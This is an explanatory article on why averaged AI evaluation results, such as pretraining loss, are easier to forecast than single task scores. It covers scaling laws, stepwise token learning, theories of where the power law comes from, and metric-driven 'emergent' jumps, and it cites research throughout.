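# Aggregation level and predictability in AI evaluation results

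## What does it mean to predict an evaluation result, and at what level?

An evaluation of an AI system is a test with a recorded result. For a language model, a program trained to continue text, the result might be the share of exam questions it answers correctly, the share of dangerous requests it refuses, or a measure of how well it predicts ordinary prose. Developers and regulators want to know many of these results before they can measure them. Developers can't test a large model until they have paid to train it, and tests before release cover only a small fraction of the requests users will later send. In both cases, people extrapolate from measurements they already have.

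Some results are much easier to extrapolate than others. A result's aggregation level is the amount of averaging behind it, and the usual view is that forecasts get worse as that level falls.

### One sum at each level

Three-digit addition can illustrate the levels. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and tested them on this and many other tasks. The scores below are for the largest model, GPT-3, with some worked examples in the prompt.

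| Level | What goes into one result | The example |
|---|---|---|
| Token | One fragment of text | The probability of the correct next fragment of "1053" |
| Question | One prompt and its answer | "What is 556 plus 497?", marked right or wrong |
| Task | Many questions of one kind | 2,000 random three-digit additions: 80.2% right |
| Benchmark | Several related tasks | Ten kinds of arithmetic: about 49% on average |
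| Set of benchmarks | Many benchmarks | 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy, drawn as one curve |
| Deployment | Everything users send | Every sum any user asks for, among all other requests |

The 49% is the unweighted mean of ten scores that range from 100% on two-digit addition to 9 or 10% on five-digit sums, and that spread can't be recovered from the mean. Each task score is already precise, since random variation in which 2,000 sums are chosen gives a score near 80% a standard error of only about 0.9 percentage points. Predicting the score of a model that does not exist yet is harder.

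### Loss and the scaling law

The result that researchers forecast best is not in the table. During their main stage of training, called pretraining, language models repeat one exercise billions of times: given some text, assign a probability to every possible next token. Loss is the score on that exercise. Over T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(correct token | the text before it)

A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.61. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is the number of equally likely options that would give the same loss. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, an old standard collection of text, which corresponds to a loss of about 3.0. OpenAI's later GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's internal source code, or a perplexity of 2.7, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity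 messen* (2026). The two figures do not measure progress between the models, because the texts differ and code is more repetitive than prose. Loss is defined per token, but a single loss figure is usually a very broad average over a great many tokens, on every subject in the test text.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates such a result to the resources behind it. The common form is

L(a) = k·a^(−α) + E

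where a is the amount of computation, data or parameters, and k, α and E are constants that researchers fit to small training runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, since no model can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The rest is a power law: multiplying a by ten always shrinks the gap above E by the same factor. With α = 0.05, for instance, a gap of 1.00 becomes 0.89 after one tenfold increase and 0.79 after two. Three constants are few enough to pin down cheaply, and that is what makes the formula useful for forecasts.

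OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a real test of this. OpenAI staff fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. They fixed their prediction of GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training began, without looking at any partial results. The actual loss was very close to the prediction. The prediction succeeded, however, for a measure that OpenAI chose partly because it tends to be less noisy than others.

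The same report also contains forecasts at lower levels of aggregation. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The team left out the 15 hardest problems, because pass rates near zero are almost impossible to estimate, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the published example, was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI adds that performance on an individual problem may occasionally get worse as models grow.

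### Larger models, or more queries

All of these forecasts extrapolate across training scale. Researchers measure small models to predict how a large one will perform, so the uncertainty is about what a different model will be able to do.

A forecast can also cover what happens when the model stays the same but the number of queries grows, from a thousand in a test to millions in use. The key quantity is the elicitation probability, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define as the chance that one output sampled for a given query shows a given behaviour. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same query can produce a harmless output many times and a harmful one once. In the addition example, Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1. If a model asked for 556 plus 497 gave 1043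 in three of a thousand samples, the estimated elicitation probability of that slip, for that query, would be 0.003.

A larger aggregate is not always easier to predict. A random sample of queries gives a good estimate of the share of all answers that will contain a slip, and a bigger sample gives a better one. For a severe harm, the question is more often whether it will happen at all, which is not an average. Even in a deployment, the largest aggregate in the table, a single output can decide the answer, and the risk can depend on a handful of queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities. A test of hundreds or thousands of queries may contain none of them, while deployed models process billions a day, as Jones and colleagues note.

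### The observation of 2022

Anthropic's paper *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that large models combine a predictable overall loss with specific capabilities, inputs and outputs that nobody can predict. This combination matters for policy, in the paper's view, because predictable loss makes investment in bigger models safer, so companies build them even though the consequences of releasing them are hard to foresee.

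The first example was three-digit addition. Models under 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion model got 8%, and the 175-billion model got 80%. The second was MMLU, a language-understanding benchmark on which guessing would score 25%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%. The third was a family of Google models that wrote programs. The share of their programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% when model size roughly doubled, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

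Ganguli and colleagues argued that a model can gain a skill suddenly while its loss changes smoothly because any one task is a tiny fraction of what the model can output, and so barely affects the overall loss. They compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average.

Ganguli and colleagues also describe a different kind of unpredictability, which arises because people can give a model inputs its developers did not plan for. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, steered it to any topic they liked, which its makers had not intended. Ganguli and colleagues also had language models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task nobody had designed them for. The largest model was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk score, and it reproduced similar racial biases. Nobody had thought to make a forecast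 in either case, so these are not examples of failed forecasts. Outputs are another source of unpredictability, since a model can give varied and sometimes false answers even to a fixed question.

The thesis makes a stronger claim about forecasting than this evidence supports. The three curves show abrupt changes, but none comes with a prediction made beforehand. For addition, a straight line through 1% at 6 billion parameters and 8% at 13 billion, plotted against the logarithm of model size, would have predicted that the largest model would get about a third of the sums right. But that is one naive method, and a better one might have come closer to the actual result. In the same paper, toxic language rose smoothly with model size, although the thesis might lead one to expect a jump in such a specific, harmful property. MMLU is also an odd example of a specific capability, because it is an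 average across 57 subjects. Gopher's score on it jumped anyway. Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a short memo with the same title, nevertheless repeats the strong version of the thesis, that individual capabilities and outputs can't be predicted in advance.

### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

The weather analogy has a simple piece of statistics behind it. Suppose a forecaster predicts the scores on n tasks. Each error has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances and n(n−1) covariances, divided by n²:

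[nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/n)

If predictions for 50 tasks each have a typical error of 10 points and the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the errors mostly cancel and the predicted average is off by about 1.4 points. If the correlation between errors is ρ = 0.3, the average is off by about 5.6 points, roughly the same as for three tasks with independent errors. Adding more tasks hardly helps, since even a thousand would leave an error of about 5.5 points. This is because the variance of the average error is proportional to ρ + (1−ρ)/n, and only the second term shrinks as the number of tasks, n, grows.

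An average is easier to forecast than the individual results behind it to the extent that the forecast errors are unrelated, because unrelated errors partly cancel. This holds even for a forecaster who understands nothing about the tasks. Averaging does not correct bias, so if every forecast is five points too low, their average is too.

Related forecasting errors are common. MMLU's 57 subjects all use multiple-choice questions, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the jumps in MMLU scores to models learning to answer such questions at all. A forecaster who misjudges when models learn this will mispredict scores in law, chemistry and history together.

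A dispute from late 2026 shows the same thing on a larger scale. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models, in an article that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. According to his figures, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability, while GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149.

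Among models with public weights, the drift is gradual but large. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, at a fixed perplexity, scores on a similar index still rise about half as fast as they do at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Such an index is about as broad an average as anyone publishes, but a forecast of it from loss alone would still have been wrong, because a new training method can raise many scores at once and averaging does not cancel errors in the same direction.

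### Smooth and predictable are different things

Smoothness and predictability are different properties, though discussions of the 2022 thesis often treat a smooth curve as a predictable one. A curve is smooth if a small increase in scale brings a small change in the result. A result is predictable if someone with access only to smaller runs, or a smaller test, can forecast it to within a useful margin. An abrupt change can therefore be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature.

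Zhao and colleagues give examples of both kinds of mismatch. They trained small networks on sums of up to 35 digits, tested them on 40 digits, and repeated this with hundreds of seeds (the random starting points of training runs). Single-layer networks never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers. This jump shows up reliably across many runs, so a forecaster who knew of it could use it.

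Above the threshold, by contrast, the runs at many sizes split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer sums and one that had largely failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the mean score rose gradually, but a single series of runs could jump from one group to the other. Suppose half the runs score 90% and half score zero. A developer who can afford only one large run has an even chance of either score, and a forecast of the mean, 45%, will be wrong by 45 points in both cases.

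Zhao and colleagues also found the two groups when they used continuous, loss-based measures, which suggests that right-or-wrong scoring does not create the split. They found the same split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small but real language model. They reset its final layers 80 times, each time retraining it on a mixture that was 10% MMLU questions. One cluster of the resulting models stayed near 0% accuracy, and the other reached at least the 25% expected from random guessing.

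The randomness also affects when a model learns a skill. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, on the task of continuing a repeated sequence. The skill appeared abruptly, at a different point in training for each seed, and some of the smaller models never learned it. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs had learned it by the end of training. Retraining the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B likewise gave consistent results where the smaller model's results had split. The seed may therefore matter mainly near the size at which a skill first becomes learnable, and much less for skills that a large model learns easily. These are all small models, though, and hardly anyone can afford to train a frontier model ten times to check whether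 the pattern holds there.

A steady trend can also mislead. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest to find problems on which larger models do worse, fell with scale until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### "Averages extrapolate well" as a claim to test

The popular summary, that averages extrapolate well and single results do not, could therefore be wrong about either. Testing it requires specifying which average to forecast and whether to extrapolate to larger models or to more queries. The forecast should be recorded before the result is known, and its error should be compared with a baseline. Averages vary less between models than single results do, so a small error on an average may not show much forecasting skill.

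Recent work partly supports both the claim and its critics. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicts an average benchmark score of 0.3837, close to the measured 0.3865. The method fits a separate scaling law to the loss on each of 17 tasks, converts each loss to an accuracy, and then averages the accuracies. However, the 17 tasks are a selected subset of the benchmark. Predictions for individual tasks have a poorer record. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes task-specific scaling laws as substantially noisier and less reliable than those for loss, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding that only a minority of them extrapolate reliably.

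Poor forecasts may also reflect poor methods. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fitted formula with a neural network that takes as input the accuracies so far and the losses on individual tokens, which an average loss discards. Its forecasts for 66 separate tasks missed by 1.99 percentage points on average, 44% less than those from the usual curves. So some of the difficulty in predicting single tasks came from discarding information before making the forecast. But 1.99 is an average over the 66 tasks, so forecasts for a few of them could still have been far off.

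## Why is average loss smooth when the loss on single tokens is not?

Average loss falls smoothly during training, but the loss on a single token may stay high for much of that time, drop abruptly and then level off. Many abrupt drops add up to a smooth curve if each is small and they happen at different times. The sum is also a power law only if the drops have a particular distribution, and researchers disagree about what produces that distribution.

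### A power law made of steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed one answer in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that predicting text takes many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, such as knowing how to continue a numbered list. They call these quanta, and a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and more training or more parameters only let them learn more quanta in the same order. They also assume that the frequencies of the quanta follow a power law, with the k-th quantum helping on a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

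If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it applies, the loss still to be removed after n skills is proportional to the summed frequencies of all the skills that remain:

L(n) − E ∝ Σ k^(−(α+1)) over all k > n, which is roughly n^(−α)/α

With α = 1 the frequencies are proportional to k^(−2). The table counts the loss removed by the most common skill as 1.

| Skills learned | Loss still to be removed | Share of it that the next skill removes |
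|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.00995 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.0009995 | 0.1% |

When a model has learned ten times as many skills, about a tenth of the loss remains, which is a power law with exponent 1. Each new skill still lowers the loss in a step, but the steps shrink relative to the remaining loss, so the curve looks smoother as the model learns more.

Relating the number of skills to the amount of data or parameters requires more assumptions. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills grows in proportion to model size, and the loss falls as a power law in model size with exponent α. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, rarer skills require more text, and the exponent for data is α/(α+1). With α = 1, a model trained on a hundred times as much data learns ten times as many skills.

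The same arithmetic shows how an extrapolation could fail without warning. Suppose the list ended at the thousandth skill. The loss still to be removed would be lower by 0.0009995 at every earlier point, and a forecaster would absorb that difference into E, because the value of E isn't known in advance. The two curves have exactly the same shape up to the thousandth skill, after which the loss stops falling but the fitted law still predicts improvement.

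Michaud and colleagues first tested the mechanism on data designed to fit it. They made 500 puzzles in which the task was to tell whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a 100-bit string was odd or even. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Small networks learned each puzzle abruptly, mostly learning common puzzles before rare ones, and the average loss fell roughly along the predicted power law. This experiment did not test whether language has the same structure.

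### One skill or many

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on each of about 10 million tokens in seven models from Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The average loss of the six smallest followed a power law in model size with exponent 0.083. The largest did not fit the curve, and the researchers left it out of the estimate.

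Most tokens had a loss close to zero and contributed little to the average. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model gave a probability between about 3% and 0.1%. Average loss therefore largely measures what a model still predicts badly.

For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size. Michaud and colleagues call these tokens monogenic, by analogy with traits controlled by a single gene, because the prediction seems to depend on one skill. For most tokens, the loss improved at several sizes. They call these tokens polygenic, on the assumption that several skills each contribute a little.

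The theory relies heavily on that assumption. If sharp curves show one skill and gradual curves show many, almost any curve fits the theory. Michaud and colleagues concede this in part. They say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one training run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could come from differences between runs.

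Their test of the frequencies is suggestive at best. They grouped 10,000 well-predicted tokens by the parameter changes that would improve each prediction, assuming that tokens which rely on the same skill need similar changes. Many groups made sense to a human reader. Group size fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, while the exponent α = 0.083 implies a slope of −1.08. They put the uncertainty in the measured slope at 0.2 or more, but slopes from −1.04 to −1.44 correspond to α between 0.04 and 0.44, and values that far apart would give very different forecasts.

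### Measuring when each token is learned

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures when models learn each token instead of assuming a set of skills. It considers three possible sources of the power law. The power law could come from the training process as a whole, for example from the optimiser or from noise. The loss on each token could itself fall as a power law. Or models could learn different tokens at different times, and the distribution of those times could produce the power law.

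A given token's loss dropped at about the same time and in about the same way in three runs with different seeds, which is evidence against noise. The curves had a plateau, a drop and another plateau, which is evidence against a separate power law for each token. The remaining explanation is that the loss drops at different times for different tokens, so the average falls smoothly.

To measure it, they fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, to the loss of each token i:

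ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ·[1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the number of training steps, the amount of data or the size of the model, and ℓ_post is the level at which the loss settles. Each token has its own drop Δ, sharpness λ and learning time τ, at which half the drop has happened. The rate at which the token's loss falls is therefore a pulse that starts close to zero, is high around τ, and returns close to zero.

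Once Wang and colleagues shifted the pulses so that their centres coincided, the average pulses of early and late tokens had nearly the same shape. They could therefore describe training with one shared pulse g and one distribution of learning times p(τ), which they call the learning-time spectrum. The average loss falls at the rate

−dL/da ≈ ∫ p(τ)·g(a − τ) dτ

This convolution places a copy of the pulse at every token's learning time and adds up the copies. When the pulse is narrow compared with the range of learning times, the sum takes the shape of the spectrum. So if p(τ) falls as τ^(−(α+1)), the rate of improvement does too, and the remaining loss falls as a^(−α). The measured spectrum was close to a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later.

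The study took more than 110 training runs, on models from 290 million to 6 billion parameters, and tested the formula along three axes.

| Axis | Models and data |
|---|---|
| Training steps | A 1.5-billion-parameter model followed over 300 billion tokens |
| Amount of data | 50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model, on 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens each |

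On every axis, the spectrum and the shared pulse together reproduced the measured rate at which the average loss fell. The method also worked on a much smaller model, with 19 million parameters. It accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variance in that model's rate of loss decrease across four combinations of training text and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

The order of learning was unsurprising, which is some evidence that the measurement is sound. Books, papers and ordinary web text came early, mathematics later and code last. Tokens also came later if they were rare or if a model could predict them only from a long stretch of preceding text.

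Abrupt drops in loss that happen at different times can average into a smooth curve, but that curve need not be a power law. In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, with equal numbers of each. The model learned short expressions before long ones and learned each answer abruptly, yet the average loss fell in a nearly straight line.

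They also used the learning times to adjust the training data. They estimated when a 290-million-parameter model learned each of a billion tokens, then ranked passages of training text by the share of their tokens learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked text and less of the lowest. Validation loss, measured on text kept out of training, fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. A similar experiment on the arithmetic task showed why this can work: the additional examples made the drops happen earlier without making the pulses any stronger. The learning times can therefore help improve training, which they could not do if they only redescribed the loss curve.

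### Does the fit find steps that are not there?

A sigmoid has exactly one transition, so a sigmoid fit gives one learning time whatever the data look like. If a token's loss drops twice, the fit will either merge the two drops or miss one. Wang and colleagues say they use the sigmoid to extract the main event from noisy curves and "not to claim exact logistic dynamics". Their fitted curves can rise as well as fall.

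The close match between the average of the fitted curves and the measured loss is a weaker check on the fits than it appears, because their errors can cancel in the average just as the steps do. The reconstruction takes its spectrum and pulse from the same token curves whose average it reproduces. It shows that differences in the shape of the drops matter little, but it does not forecast the loss. Tokens that no model has learned yet have no learning time to measure, so a forecaster would have to extrapolate the spectrum instead of the loss.

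*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) followed a million tokens through five training runs of a 124-million-parameter model and fitted each token's loss curve with 25 connected straight segments, which are more flexible than a sigmoid. The fits showed sudden drops in loss, but also sudden rises that the sigmoid leaves out, where a model got worse at a token it had predicted well and sometimes recovered later. In one example, from a text about a software tool called fastlane, the model has to continue "fast" with "lane", and the loss on that token went up and down during training.

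So a single drop between two plateaus is a simplified description of a token's loss, as the polygenic tokens in Pythia already suggested. The average over many tokens is still smooth if their losses change at different times, whether each loss changes once, changes several times, or reverses.

Average loss would be less smooth if the losses on a large group of tokens changed together. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such groups by clustering pieces of text whose losses changed in similar ways. They found clusters that corresponded to recognisable skills, and they argue that breakthroughs happen throughout training but are hidden when loss is reported as a single figure. How much a breakthrough shows in the average depends on the size of the group. If the loss on one token in a thousand drops by 0.8 at the same moment,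 a typical amount in Wang and colleagues' data, the average falls by 0.0008, which is too little to notice on a loss curve. If the loss on one token in twenty drops by that much, the average falls by 0.04, which might well be visible.

### Abrupt changes that repeat

Much of the timing of the drops is not random, so the loss on a single token may be partly predictable. Chang and colleagues compared five runs with different seeds and different orders of the training text, and found that learning times for the same tokens had a correlation of 0.84 between runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Even the ups and downs in the loss on "lane" looked alike from run to run.

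The frequency of a token in the training text accounted for 76% of the variance in learning times. Token counts are available before training starts, so we can roughly guess the order in which a model will learn tokens. However, the result comes from one small model size, and it concerns when a token's loss falls, not how low it ends up.

The regularity weakens for the tokens that models learn last. When Wang and colleagues trained models on two different mixtures of the arithmetic problems, the two learning orders had a correlation of 0.87, but examples learned late changed position much more than those learned early. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models trained with different random seeds. Predictions for common tokens and for grammatical words such as "of" converged sooner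 and more reliably than those for rare tokens and content words. The smaller models' predictions diverged early in training and never fully converged again.

This is a problem for forecasting because the late and rare tokens are the ones a larger model has yet to learn. Whole skills can also be unstable even when single tokens are stable. Baherwani and colleagues found that the ability to continue a repeated sequence can appear at quite different points in different runs.

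### How much averaging is enough?

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that loss curves become regular well below the level of a whole test set. They had rejected power laws for single tokens, but here they fitted power laws to the loss on whole samples of training text and used them to predict how much the loss on each sample would improve. At each stage of training, they gave more weight to the samples with the largest predicted improvement. A 290-million-parameter model trained this way on 5 billion tokens reached the same loss about 1.12 times as fast as one trained normally.

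Average loss may be smooth because a drop on one token barely moves the average of a sample of 1,000. But tokens in the same document are related. A page about fastlane may use the name a dozen times, and a model that learns the name will improve on all those tokens at once. Averaging over a document should therefore smooth the loss less than averaging over the same number of tokens from unrelated texts, just as correlated errors limit the benefit of averaging over tasks.

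The speed-up also doesn't show that the forecast for each document was accurate. The method only needed to rank documents well enough to favour the more promising ones, and a ranking can do that even when many of the predictions it is based on are poor.

### Where the power law comes from

If staggered steps explain the smoothness, researchers still disagree about what causes the spread of learning times. The answer matters to forecasters because it determines whether the exponent will hold when the data or the architecture changes.

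One group of theories derives the power law from the statistics of language. Debowski's *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Under stated assumptions, it deduces that the number of different words in a text grows as a power of the text's length, then that the text's information content does too, and finally that loss follows a scaling law.

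Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and predicted the exponent. Their idea is that more data lets a model use words from further back. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−β), while the sampling noise in a text of P tokens is about P^(−1/2). A model can exploit a link only where it exceeds the noise, so the usable distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty about the next token, in turn, falls towards its limit as n^(−γ) when n preceding tokens are available. Putting the two together gives

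exponent for data = γ/(2β)

Both γ and β are properties of the text. For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 give a predicted exponent of 0.185. The prediction for a collection of Wikipedia articles is 0.141. Models trained on these texts had loss curves consistent with both values, and no constant was adjusted to fit the curves. Each distance has its own data threshold, which agrees with the finding that models learn a token later when it depends on a longer context. However, the test covered usable distances of only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models work with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

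Loss can follow a power law even when nothing in the training data does. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small language models on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points with randomly placed links, which produces sequences without power laws. The loss still followed a power law, with exponents of about 0.75 for data and 1.03 for model size, and a power law fitted much better than an exponential. But these exponents are far larger than those usually found for language, and in this setting even simply counting transitions gives an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/D for D tokens of data. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the power law for language has the same origin.

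Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, point to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. To put nearly all the probability on one token, a model must make its scores very large. Let β now stand for their typical size. In a simplified one-layer model, the excess loss is about c/β for some constant c. Training changes β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is c/β², so progress slows as β grows:

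dβ/dt ∝ 1/β², so β ∝ t^(1/3) and L − E ∝ t^(−1/3)

The time t is roughly the number of training steps. The exponent of 1/3 does not depend on the details of the data, as long as the correct distributions are concentrated on a few tokens. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) reports fitted exponents between 0.31 and 0.37 in four of the Pythia models. The simplified model does not yet explain why the scores in the Pythia models stopped growing late in training while the loss kept falling at the same rate. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports the same exponent in small models whenever any one softmax layer has to produce concentrated distributions, including the layers that select which earlier tokens to use.

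This theory is compatible with the stepwise account because in the one-layer model, too, the power law exists only in the average. If the scores of the best and second-best tokens for some input differ by βg, the loss on that input falls roughly as e^(−βg), which is much faster than a power law once β exceeds 1/g. The model therefore finishes learning that input at a time of order 1/g³. If small values of g are about as common as slightly larger ones, the share of inputs not yet learned at time t is proportional to t^(−1/3), so learning times are heavy-tailed even though the data contain no power law.

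Either the data or softmax could therefore have produced the spectrum that Wang and colleagues measured. Their comparison of seeds rules out random noise, but not a slowdown that softmax causes in every run. Their arithmetic experiment is better evidence for the role of data, since the loss did not follow a power law even though every problem had a single correct answer. But the one-third law applies only once a model is close to its target, and the model still did badly on the longest problems.

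The theories predict very different gains from more data. A hundred times more data shrinks a gap of 1.00 above E to 0.52 if the exponent is 0.141, and to 0.22 if it is 1/3. Measured exponents do not cleanly decide between the theories, partly because they depend on how the researcher treats E. Liu and colleagues suggest that an influential 2020 estimate of 0.095 was too low because E was implicitly set to zero. A later estimate that allowed for E, from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, was 0.28.

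Liu and Gore suggest that each kind of theory may be right at a different stage of training. Early on, when a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, the statistics of language would set the exponent. Later, as the predictions sharpen, the one-third law would apply instead. A forecaster who fitted only the early stage would predict too little improvement, even if the curve were smooth. OpenAI's accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss suggests that no large change of this kind happened between its small runs and the full model.

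## Why can the score on one task jump while the loss falls smoothly?

A task score often jumps even though it averages over many questions, which should make it smooth for the same reason that loss is. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition, for example, rose from 8% to 80% between one model size and the next. A scoring rule that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can turn steady improvement into a sudden jump. The model itself can also change abruptly on most of a task's questions at about the same time. Forecasters can often correct for the scoring rule by choosing a better metric. If the model itself changes abruptly, the best forecast may be a probability that it will have the skill.

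### All-or-nothing scoring

These jumps are usually called emergent abilities, after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concludes that extrapolating from the smaller models is not enough to predict it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric.

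Their argument starts with a single token. If the loss on a token is ℓ, the model gives the correct token a probability p = e^(−ℓ). Suppose an answer counts as right only if all L of its tokens are right, and that errors on different tokens are independent. Then

exact match ≈ p^L = e^(−Lℓ)

For an answer of 30 tokens, this gives:

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
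|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 9.0 | 0.002% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 6.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 3.0 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.3 | 74% |

The model improves from each row to the next, but the exact-match score hardly moves until each token is about 90% likely to be right. Small models also look worse than they are, because a test of ordinary size can't detect their very low scores. A model with an exact-match rate of 0.12% would get every question wrong on about four out of five 200-question tests.

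Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo suggest measuring token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct an answer. They tested this on four GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. On longer answers, accuracy rose abruptly with model size, but the edit distance for the same outputs fell gradually. Using more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model sometimes gave an exact answer. However, they tested only four models across a 500-fold range of sizes, so an abrupt change between two of them could easily look gradual.

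A similar conversion removes the jump in the earlier scores on three-digit addition. If the answer consists of three independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% of digits being right. The share of correct digits rises by about 64 points per tenfold increase in model size between 6 and 13 billion parameters, and by about 44 points per tenfold increase from there to 175 billion. But the converted scores still don't give a good forecast. A straight line through the first two points would reach 100% at about 100 billion parameters, and GPT-3 still got a fifth of the sums wrong at 175 billion.

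Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, to see how common the problem was. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that a researcher had listed there appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or a right-or-wrong mark for multiple choice. This figure doesn't show how many of the jumps would disappear under another metric. Better evidence on that comes from tasks on which LaMDA, a family of Google models, had improved abruptly. When they rescored those tasks with a continuous metric, the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps on purpose, for example by giving image classifiers credit only for recognising several handwritten digits in a row. They say their results don't rule out real emergent abilities.

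A sharp curve like this can still be predictable. Under the formula above, −ln(exact match) equals L times the loss, so if the loss follows a power law, −ln(exact match) does too. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a relation of this form for benchmark scores, as long as the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed.

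However, converting back to accuracy magnifies forecasting errors. If a forecaster predicts a per-token accuracy of 0.95 and the true figure is 0.96, exact match will be 29% instead of 21%. The assumption that token errors are independent matters even more. If all the wrong tokens fell in the same tenth of the answers, a token accuracy of 90% would mean that 90% of answers were entirely right, rather than the 4% implied by independence.

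### From loss to a multiple-choice answer

A model's score on a multiple-choice question depends on the wrong options as well as the correct one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces this calculation step by step for five model families on twelve benchmarks.

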